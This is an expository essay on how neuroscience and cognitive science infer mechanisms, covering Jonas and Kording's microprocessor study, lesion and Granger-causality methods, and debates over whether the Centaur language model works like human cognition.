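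So response times alone ruled out many explanations, but they did not show what people were rotating in their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that it was "as if" people rotated an image at a steady rate. A program that stored each cube's position as three numbers and updated them a few degrees at a time would also take longer over larger angles, and the psychologist John Anderson later proved that rival models can produce the same response times.

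### A chip with known workings

Neuroscientists can rarely check their methods against ground truth, meaning a correct account of the system that is known independently of the method being tested. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a computer chip, whose workings are known, as if it were an animal. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined researchers who fit a motherboard with a cap of electrodes, photograph its heat, and collect a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. They learn which parts are active and which are necessary, but not how a computer works.

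The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, were connected. They used that wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's three "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

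They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Small stores called registers hold the numbers the chip is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Would the methods of neuroscience lead anyone to a description like that?

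### Recording from the chip

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the wiring. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but these transistors occupy different types of position in the circuit. An algorithm found several such types by sorting the transistors around three of the registers by their pattern of connections. Some held a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, some mostly turned "on" signals into "off" signals, and some controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording call the result "superficially impressive", which is slightly too harsh, since those positions do matter to how the chip works. But they could name the groups only because they already knew the circuit, and no available method can identify an adder from such groups.

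Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve cell firing. They plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the last pixel drawn, because physiologists often look for cells "tuned" to some feature of the world. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present has any direct role in setting it. The game probably went through stages that differed both in colour and in what the chip was doing, so the two varied together. The physiologist whom Marom and colleagues imagined studying their Lego robot made much the same mistake.

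Correlations between transistors were no more revealing. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that each transistor switched independently. But a model that assumed independence predicted poorly how many would switch on together. Physiologists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination in nerve cells, and often treat it as a clue to how the cells interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way and produce very similar statistics, so we cannot infer much about the kind of interaction from them.

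Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over regions of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner averages over many cells. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow rhythms were stronger than fast ones in about the same proportions as in a brain. Some neuroscientists take those proportions as a sign that the brain operates near a tipping point between different patterns of activity. The chip does not operate near such a point, and its regional rhythms were by-products of the program it was running.

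To trace influences between regions, they used Granger causality, a method that compares two predictions. Call the activity of one region Y and that of another X. The first prediction of Y uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + a₂Y(t − 2) + … + error.

The second adds the past of X:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + a₂Y(t − 2) + … + b₁X(t − 1) + b₂X(t − 2) + … + error.

If adding X makes the errors in predicting Y reliably smaller, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. A common measure of the effect is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without X to the error variance with X. If the variance falls from 4 to 3, the effect is ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, and if X doesn't help, the effect is ln 1 = 0. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions.

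The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Granger causality measures prediction, and one thing can predict another without causing it. A falling barometer helps to forecast rain, even for someone who knows how much it rained yesterday, because the weather affects both. Including other regions in the analysis solves this problem only if researchers have recorded the common cause.

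Finally, while the chip ran Space Invaders, Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six underlying signals. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. Two of the signals followed opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These findings were correct, but knowing that a chip has a clock does not explain what it does between ticks. Jonas and Kording also recognised the signals by comparing them with 25 they already knew, so a researcher without that list would not have known what the six represented.

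### Breaking the chip

Lesions ought to do better, because they are interventions. If a game stops working when a researcher changes one transistor and nothing else, the change caused the failure. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors there was no effect, and for 1,560 every game failed. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

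Unlike the tuning curves, these results identified real causes, but they don't show that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Its transistors carry out small operations, like adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Which transistors a game needs depends on the operations it uses as it starts up, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the findings would carry over to other games.

Psychologists often rely on a more careful test called a double dissociation, in which damage to one part spoils task A but not task B, and damage to another part spoils B but not A. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that these patterns reveal the components of a capability, even when they don't show where in the brain the components are. It is right that identifying components and locating them are separate questions. But if damaging one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong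 and damaging another stopped only Space Invaders, that would also be a double dissociation, even though the chip has no separate component for either game.

Lesioning parts one at a time can also mislead us about their importance. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons that played Space Invaders poorly, then damaged it in every way they could. One output neuron stood for "do nothing". Removing it and all 11 of its connections did not change the score. But cutting one of those connections, a loop through which the neuron inhibited itself, did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network.

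This happened because another input was pushing the neuron to fire, and the loop was holding it back. Cutting only the loop made the neuron fire too much, and the player froze. Removing the whole neuron left no firing to hold back. Cutting both the loop and the input restored the score. Neurologists have likewise found that, in animals and people, a second injury sometimes undoes the effect of the first.

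Fakhar and Hilgetag dealt with this using the Shapley value, which game theorists invented to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. It averages what a part adds to the score over many combinations of the other parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network scores 100 when it has the input without the loop, and 300 in the other three cases. The loop adds 300 − 100 = 200 when the input is present and 0 when it isn't, so its value is the average, 100. The input changes the score by 100 − 300 = −200 without the loop and by 0 with it, so its value is −100. A lesion to the input alone would have shown no effect. The number of combinations doubles with each extra part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample them even for this small network. They stress that the value measures how much a part contributes, not what it does. They worked out what the loop did from the activity of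 the neurons around it.

Lesions in living brains are also hard to interpret because damage in one place can disturb a distant place. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses Grobstein's argument that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but never necessary. If an animal can still perform the behaviour after surgery, the remaining circuit must be adequate. But a failure doesn't prove that the removed part was necessary, because the remaining circuit might have been enough if the injury hadn't disturbed it. The paper accepts this argument where patients recover or where several circuits can do the same job, but not where the same damage produces the same lasting symptom in everyone.

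Lesion network mapping, a method that combines lesions with correlations, was disputed in 2026. To find the network behind a disorder, researchers start from the sites of patients' injuries and use scans of healthy people to find other regions whose activity correlates with activity at those sites. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues re-examined the data in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) and found very similar networks for addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy. More than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials depend on such maps, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*. If a method gives almost the same map whatever the disorder, then by the law of likelihood the map is hardly evidence about any of them. Defenders reply that the critics have overstated the overlap, though Michael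 Fox, one of the method's developers, said in The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that the method might have been overdue for reassessment.

### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the chip study at a workshop, some of the audience said they had once had the same idea, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He objected that brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. In a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip runs any program on the same hardware.

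Jonas and Kording agree that people should be wary of generalising from chips to brains, but they think most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and they could record or change anything in it. This is a good answer to the points about variability, spare circuits and learning, which all make a brain harder to study, but a weaker one to the point about software. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, so nobody should expect to find a part for Donkey Kong. Evolution may well have produced parts of the brain that specialise in faces or in swimming, and lesions would be more informative there. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than their chip.

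Jonas and Kording also concede that starting up a game uses many operations at once, and that lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. They add that neuroscientists have the same trouble, since hardly any task needs just one function of the brain. But Shepard and Metzler didn't need a task that used only one function. They compared the same task at different angles, so the time spent seeing the drawings and pulling the lever stayed much the same and didn't affect the slope. Jonas and Kording never varied the chip's instructions in that controlled way. Their study is therefore strong evidence against what they call the "naïve use" of these methods, but weaker evidence against a well-designed experiment.

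They also left out a useful intervention. Benster suggests in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* stimulating small groups of parts and recording what comes out. Doing this to a few transistors could reveal a logic gate, and doing it to a larger group could reveal an adder. Researchers have already stimulated small groups of cells in young zebrafish to trace their influence on other cells. The same researchers found that destroying cells active during swimming had very mixed effects, and in one area it made the fish swim more often. In a brain, though, nobody can be sure where one module ends and the next begins, or even whether the brain has modules like a chip's.

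### Attention without a mechanism

Unlike Jonas and Kording, psychologists who study attention have lacked a clear idea of what they are looking for. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) disagree with William James, who wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. Textbooks attribute many abilities to attention, including picking out one voice or object, searching for a target, doing two tasks at once and staying alert for hours. One mechanism seems unlikely to produce them all, and experiments can separate most of them. Researchers also use the word both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. For example, saying that people notice a bright light because it attracts their attention doesn't explain why they notice it.

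Neuroscientists have argued for more than four decades about whether the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, controls attention or intention, and more data has not helped. Cells in the region respond according to where an animal is attending, and people with damage there often ignore one side of space. But the region is also closely connected to areas that plan movement, and its cells respond differently to the same object depending on what the animal is about to do with it. Researchers had evidence from lesions and stimulation as well as recordings, so the problem wasn't only that they relied on correlations. Hommel and colleagues think that the two words don't correspond to separate things in the brain.

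In *Learning from history*, Hommel and Colzato (2015) criticize what they call the analytic approach, in which researchers take an everyday word, try to define it, divide it into subfunctions and look for the processes behind each one. They ran into a problem with this approach in their own work, after finding that raising people's dopamine levels improved their ability to come up with varied ideas. Because dopamine is also linked to mood, reviewers asked them to rule out mood as the explanation. That may be impossible if mood and creativity share a process.

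Hommel and colleagues propose an alternative taken from Braitenberg, a synthetic approach that starts with a simple process and examines how many phenomena it can explain. They start with the tectum, the part of the midbrain that Knudsen inactivated in owls. An early fish with two predators ahead, one 20 degrees to the left and one 20 degrees to the right, can average the two directions of escape and flee straight backwards. If the two animals are prey instead, averaging would send the fish between them and it would miss both. A circuit for approaching things therefore needs cells that suppress one another until only one stays active. The fish then ignores one thing to deal with another, which is how James described attention, although no part of the circuit is specifically for attention.

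The explanation is appealing, but Hommel and colleagues describe the circuit without building it, so nobody has tested how much of human attention it would reproduce. It also depends on experiments by other researchers, who found the tectum's map for approaching things by stimulating the brains of lampreys. Hommel and colleagues insist that a synthesis is valuable only if its parts correspond to real biological processes.

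Other researchers have tried to save the concept of attention. The Brains Blog's *What is Attention?* defends an idea from the 1980s, that attention is selection for action. The various abilities would then have something in common, but many different mechanisms could do the selecting. The organisers of the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Attention* (2024) asked whether the field was in crisis, and observed that most of it had carried on as before. A defender of measurement could add that experimenters exposed the problem. They refuted the idea of a single attention system by separating one kind of attention from another, without having to build anything.

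### When recordings can identify a mechanism

A stronger defence is that recordings from brains may reveal more than recordings from chips. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that two facts about neurons, that they can't fire at a negative rate and that firing costs energy, push each one towards representing a single thing. Suppose two neurons have to carry two independent quantities, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the energy a neuron uses is the square of its firing rate. If each neuron carries one quantity, the average total cost is 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The neurons could carry the same information by firing at rates of

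(x + y)/√2 and (x − y + 1)/√2,

where the added 1 keeps the second rate from going below zero. The average cost is then 7/12 + 7/12 ≈ 1.17. Mixing the quantities uses 75% more energy, so a thrifty brain should keep them apart, and a physiologist recording from one cell has a fair chance of finding out what it represents. The designers of the 6502 had no such reason to give each transistor a meaning of its own.

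Whittington and Dorrell's examples include dopamine neurons, whose activity helped show that the brain learns from the difference between the reward it predicts and the reward it gets. Computer scientists had already worked out a method of learning like this, so physiologists had a specific method to recognise. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one in their chip. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows what procedure to look for.

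Researchers can also improve the methods by practising on systems with known workings. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) returns to the 6502. The researchers changed one transistor at a time to see which others it affected, then used the results to train and test a program that infers such influences from recordings. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish that responds to moving images. Given the fish's recorded activity and a map of which cells connect to which, one model correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and came close to their true strengths. For a real fish, researchers would have to get the map from anatomy and check the answer by stimulating or silencing cells.

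## If a model behaves like a person, does it work like one?

Someone who cannot look inside a system, or does not trust what recordings from it seem to show, can still compare its behaviour with a model's. If the model gives the same answers as people and makes the same mistakes, it may seem to work the way they do. This inference has become common now that artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, match people on a wide range of tasks.

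### The logic of a match

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated this kind of reasoning into formal logic. They took claims from published studies that compare networks with brains and behaviour, and argued that many have this form:

1. If a model's output correlates with human data, the model does what humans do.
2. This model's output correlates with human data.
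3. Therefore this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the opening premise is false. Different mechanisms can produce the same capability, and things with nothing in common can correlate. Guest and Martin cite a demonstration that the activity of neurons in mouse brains correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency. What researchers really believe, they argue, is the same sentence turned round:

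1. If a model does what humans do, its output correlates with human data.
2. This model's output correlates with human data.
3. Therefore this model does what humans do.

Now both premises can be true and the conclusion still false. Drawing the conclusion anyway is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a digital circuit. Good clockwork makes a clock show the right time, but so can a digital circuit, so showing the right time doesn't prove that a clock has clockwork inside.

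When the data don't match, the corrected premise does support the conclusion that the model doesn't do what humans do. Guest and Martin observe that researchers rarely draw this conclusion. For example, a network that classifies photographs may label a panda a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in a way no person would notice. Researchers usually infer that the network needs different training, not that it is the wrong kind of model. This can be reasonable, because every model leaves things out on purpose and one of those omissions may cause the mismatch. But researchers are no longer testing a model if they count every match in its favour and excuse every mismatch.

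How well one similarity predicts another also depends on what is being compared. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton: measuring the melting point of one sample of a chemical element tells you the melting point of all samples, but this doesn't work for wax, which can be a mixture of various substances. Guest and Martin find the same faulty reasoning in comparisons of monkeys with humans, but Norton's example suggests that those comparisons are safer than comparisons of networks with humans. Unlike networks, monkeys inherited their brains from an ancestor they share with humans, which is a reason to expect similar mechanisms.

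### When a match counts

Scientists can't avoid reasoning backwards from evidence to causes. Guest and Martin accept inference to the best explanation as long as researchers have good explanations to choose between, even though it has the same form as the fallacy. By the law of likelihood, a match supports a model over a rival if the rival would probably have failed to produce it.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a participant chooses between two slot machines for 100 rounds. The left machine pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, but after round 50 the odds swap. Suppose, for simplicity, that someone picks the left machine for 55 rounds and the right machine for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, even though it ignores rewards. But if the rule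 made the choices itself, starting with the left machine, it would choose that machine all 100 times.

Those 98 successes are almost no evidence about whether the participant learns from rewards, because a learner and a repeater would both have produced them. The one switch is much better evidence. Suppose a learner has a 0.9 chance of switching within ten rounds of the swap, and a repeater with occasional lapses has a 0.05 chance. Seeing the switch then raises the probability that the participant is a learner from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

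A match is also only weak evidence of a human-like mechanism if the modeller adjusted a flexible model until it fit the human data, because the model would probably have fit whatever its mechanism. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who warned in 1988 that a single network could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. They also note that authors often soften their conclusions with "may", but readers can still make the fallacious inference.

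### Anderson's mimicry argument

Even if a model matches people's behavior in many experiments, it may not work the way they do, as John Anderson showed in 1978. Psychologists were then arguing over whether people store what they see as something like pictures or something like sentences, and mental rotation was one of their main pieces of evidence. Anderson pointed out that every experiment tests a form of storage together with the processes that use it, and that a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

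Think of a model as three steps. It encodes a stimulus s as an internal representation E(s), transforms that with a process T, and decodes the result with D, so that

response = D(T(E(s))).

Now take a different form of representation, and suppose that a rule f translates each state of the old form into exactly one state of the new, and that f⁻¹ translates it back. A second model can use the new form throughout:

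- it encodes the stimulus as f(E(s));
- it transforms this by applying f⁻¹, then T, then f;
- it decodes the result by applying f⁻¹, then D.

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the response is again D(T(E(s))). No stimulus can make the two models respond differently.

Two simple processes can give the same answers in different ways. One person might multiply 8 by 4 in the ordinary way. Another might replace each number with its exponent as a power of 2, so that 8 becomes 3 and 4 becomes 2, add the exponents to get 5, and convert that back into 2⁵ = 32. Both methods give the same answer for every pair of positive numbers.

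Response times don't automatically show which model is right, because a theorist may also be free to choose how long each step takes. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, replied in 1979 that a model that mimics another often has to do extra work, so it isn't guaranteed to match the original's timing. Theorists therefore have fewer models to choose from when they are less free to adjust the processes, such as when they have to take the time for each step from a separate experiment, as Dansereau did for mental multiplication.

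Errors can help in the same way. Suppose a slip of memory changes a stored number by 1. Someone who has stored 8 and multiplies by 4 will answer 36 or 28. Someone who has stored the power 3 will answer 64 or 16. A defender of ordinary multiplication could explain answers like 64 by assuming that slips of memory double or halve a number. An experimenter can test that assumption by checking whether people make the same slips when they only have to repeat a number back. Anderson thought that physiological evidence could decide between the two kinds of representation, and that without it theorists would have to rely on considerations such as simplicity and efficiency.

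### Centaur and Psych-101

The largest recent attempt to match human behaviour is a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted one model that could predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They presented it as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell had called for. They began with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, a network with about 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Meta had trained it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next.

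They assembled the human data, called Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each experiment by hand as text. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what one participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next in each round of the session.

Binz and colleagues then trained Llama further on these transcripts, a step known as fine-tuning. They left its original parameters alone and added a small correction to its layers. If a layer turns an input X into XW, where W is a grid of parameters, the corrected layer gives

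Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

L₁ is a tall grid with only 8 columns, L₂ is a wide grid with only 8 rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a W of 8,192 by 8,192, training sets 131,072 new numbers instead of adjusting about 67 million. The additions totaled 0.15% of Llama's parameters. During training, the model was scored only on predicting the participants' responses, so it learned to predict choices and not the wording around them.

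Binz and colleagues scored each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. A lower score is better. Guessing between two options scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then on experiments not in its training data. The table gives average scores for Centaur, Llama without the fine-tuning, and the models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the experiments offer different choices.

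| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Two-option task extended to three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a topic missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model would score 0.44 if it gave every choice participants actually made a probability of 64%. The specialised models' score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. However, Namazova and colleagues point out that the comparison put those models at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. In this comparison, each specialised model had to use one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read the participant's earlier choices in the transcript.

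The familiar task with a new story is called the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two rockets. One usually flies to the red planet and the other to the blue planet, but each goes to the wrong planet 30% of the time. There the player picks one of two aliens, who may give treasure, and each alien's chance of giving it changes slowly. Suppose the rocket that usually goes to the red planet goes to the blue one instead, and an alien there gives treasure. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same rocket again. A player who considers the routes will take the other rocket, because it usually goes to the blue planet. Some people use one strategy, some use the other, and some use a mixture. The new version replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

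Predicting the next choice from a real person's record is a fairly easy test, as the slot machines showed. So Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play whole games by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In the two-step task, its runs covered the same range as people's, from pure repetition to pure route-planning. In a study about predicting other players' moves, Centaur was 64% accurate for human players but only 35% for artificial ones, which people in the original study had also struggled to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant the model had picked up on something important for human cognition.

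Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results. In the slot machine task, where they used a simulated learner rather than people for comparison, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. They also tested both models on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find out. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this task and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better option, and found no sign that the number of remaining rounds affected Centaur as it affects people.

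### Brain activity and a simpler model

Binz and colleagues also asked whether training on behaviour had made Centaur's internal states more like human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted activity from the model's internal states, then tested it on held-back scans. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's did. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, the advantage was tiny and reached statistical significance only when the researchers pooled all the layers.

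Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call the claim of alignment overblown in *Not Even Wrong*. Any system that does the two-step task well must track the same rockets, planets and rewards, so its internal states will carry information about any part of the brain that also tracks them. The better prediction may therefore mean only that Centaur's states contain more information about the task, not that Centaur processes it as a brain does.

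The most useful part of the *Nature* paper may be its last experiment, which used Centaur to find a model that people can understand. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the rules in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better.

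The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had predicted badly. In all of these, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. If σ is the share given to trusting the best expert, the four experts' ratings get the weights

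σ × (1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1).

Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. Counting the experts favours B by two to one. But with σ at 0.7, the four experts' weights are 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875, so A gets a total of 1 and B gets about 0.86. The model therefore predicts a slight preference for A. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

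This improved the account of people's choices without assuming that Centaur works like a person, because Centaur was used only to show which choices were predictable. But the interpretation runs into Anderson's problem. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. Yet the blend of rules is itself a sum of weighted ratings, with the four weights just given, so someone who mixes the two rules would make the same choices as someone who adds ratings with those weights. The comparison counts only against the weights in the original study, which were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

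### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur responds as a person would, it should need the task instructions. Liu and Ding tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks where Centaur's predictions had been best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. In another, they deleted everything except the participant's key presses. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained.

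Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When it had only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not really understand the instructions.

The key-press result is the most telling because it shows that, on some tasks, a model can beat the specialised models without any information about what the participant was choosing between. Success on those tasks is therefore poor evidence of human-like decision-making. The result with the misleading order is harder to interpret. A person who received that order would press J every time, but the transcripts came from people who had received the real instructions and did not always press J. The best way to predict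 their next choice was to ignore the order. That Centaur did not follow the order shows that it predicts transcripts, as Binz and colleagues trained it to do, which is different from simulating someone who reads the instructions and follows them.

Centaur's defenders can also point out that on every task it did better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it must make some use of the context. Liu and Ding acknowledge this, but suggest that the original text may have helped because it resembled the training data. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader programme was "not refuted", partly because Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks. He did think they had shifted the burden of proof.

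Live Science added that the critics had not addressed Centaur's success with people outside its training data. That success rules out the simplest worry, that Centaur had memorised individual participants. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because new participants in the same experiment are likely to repeat and alternate much as the old ones did. Ding compared this to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers, which go unnoticed as long as the new exam has the same quirks. The tests with a new story, a third option and logical reasoning answer Liu and Ding better, since they changed more than the participants.

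### Could Centaur have been wrong?

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has faced too few severe tests, lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and would not explain anything even if it behaved perfectly. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes two of their experiments. In a short-term memory test, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction time test, the researchers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond.

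These results show a mismatch between Centaur's behavior and people's, from which we can validly infer that the two work differently. If Centaur remembered things as people do, it would forget most of a list of 256 digits. It doesn't, so its memory works differently. Its predictions may still be good in the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but the mismatch is good evidence against treating it as a model of how people do those experiments when memory matters.

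Orr and colleagues make a broader complaint. Their title is a physicist's insult for a theory too loose to be proved wrong. Any serious theory of cognition rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve simply because time has passed, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think that Centaur could reproduce such results as easily as the real ones, given suitable data. Its success would then tell us little about people, since it would have succeeded whatever people were like.

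This is a strong objection to treating the *method* as a theory, but it applies less to the finished model, which makes definite predictions. Some of these, such as those about magic carpets, could easily have turned out wrong. But a failure would have been harder to diagnose in Centaur than in a simpler model. When the specialised rule about expert ratings failed, Binz and colleagues could see which part to change. If Centaur had failed, the fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind.

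Orr and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource and suggest some fairer comparisons. None of the specialised models in the *Nature* paper was built in a cognitive architecture such as Newell's Soar, which spells out mental steps and applies them to many tasks. Nor did the comparison use detailed records of how people reach a decision, such as their eye movements or what they say while thinking aloud. They also note that nobody had given people the text version of the experiments. Someone who reads "you see colour1" may not do the same thing as someone who sees a coloured light.

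### The ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the error they see in such claims the "ascription fallacy". It occurs when someone takes a machine's human-level performance as a sign of human-like computation, and then explains the machine's output with the theory that explains the human's. In the two-step task, for example, psychologists explain a person's switch to the other rocket by saying the person planned a route. Someone who concluded that Centaur also planned a route, just because it made the same switch, would be committing the fallacy.

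Da Pelo and colleagues wanted to show that a good score proves little, so they gave the two-step task to five general-purpose language models that had not had Centaur's training. The models could look up a file describing the rewards. Their scores, where lower is better, ranged from about 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to about 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. All five did better than the specialised model (0.61) and the older Llama (0.63), but none matched Centaur's published score of 0.51.

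These numbers don't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur does. Centaur still had the best score. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by asking each model for the same choice 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the network. The file also included information about which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round. When the researchers removed it, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from tossing a coin.

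But this weakness makes the study a better illustration of its own argument. No participant could know in advance which alien would give a reward, so models that looked up the answer were certainly not working like people. They still scored within a few hundredths of Centaur. A model can therefore score about 0.5 on this task using a mechanism that people are known not to use.

Da Pelo and colleagues also had three models generate patterns of brain activity during the task, and two produced patterns that correlated with human ones at above 0.9. This result is weaker than it sounds because the instructions included an example of how activity typically varies across 14 brain regions. A model could therefore do well by repeating roughly the same pattern every time. That would not have worked in the study by Binz and colleagues, which tested each region separately. Their correlations peaked at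 about 0.37, but the two sets of figures measure different things.

Da Pelo and colleagues propose judging models by their structure as well as their output. From the standard theory of how people do the two-step task, they drew up four requirements:

- the model adjusts its estimates of value a little after each reward;
- it combines the chances of reaching each planet with the value of going there;
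- it holds information in memory between the choice and the reward;
- its memory has a limited capacity, like a person's.

They judged that Centaur met only the requirement to hold information in memory. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure. These requirements make "works like a person" precise enough to test, but they assume the standard theory of people is right, and the researchers used Centaur's general design to judge whether it met some of them. A network with no separate part for combining routes and rewards might still combine them somewhere in its many layers. Binz and colleagues suggest examining Centaur's internal states as a next step. To find out whether such a process drives its choices, someone would also have to alter those states and see whether the choices change.

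The same study includes a good objection to using response times to narrow the choice of mechanism. People take longer over choices they are unsure about, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty predicted human response times better than the other models' did. But they calculated this uncertainty from Centaur's predictions of people's choices, not from its computing time, which depends on the hardware rather than on how hard a person would find the choice. So the finding adds little to the evidence from the choices themselves.

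### Finding theories with an imperfect copy

A model with the wrong mechanism may still help researchers look for the right one. Namazova and colleagues compare such a model to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They think a reliable simulator of participants could be similarly useful, but that Centaur isn't reliable enough yet. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests using models like Centaur to simulate particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits.

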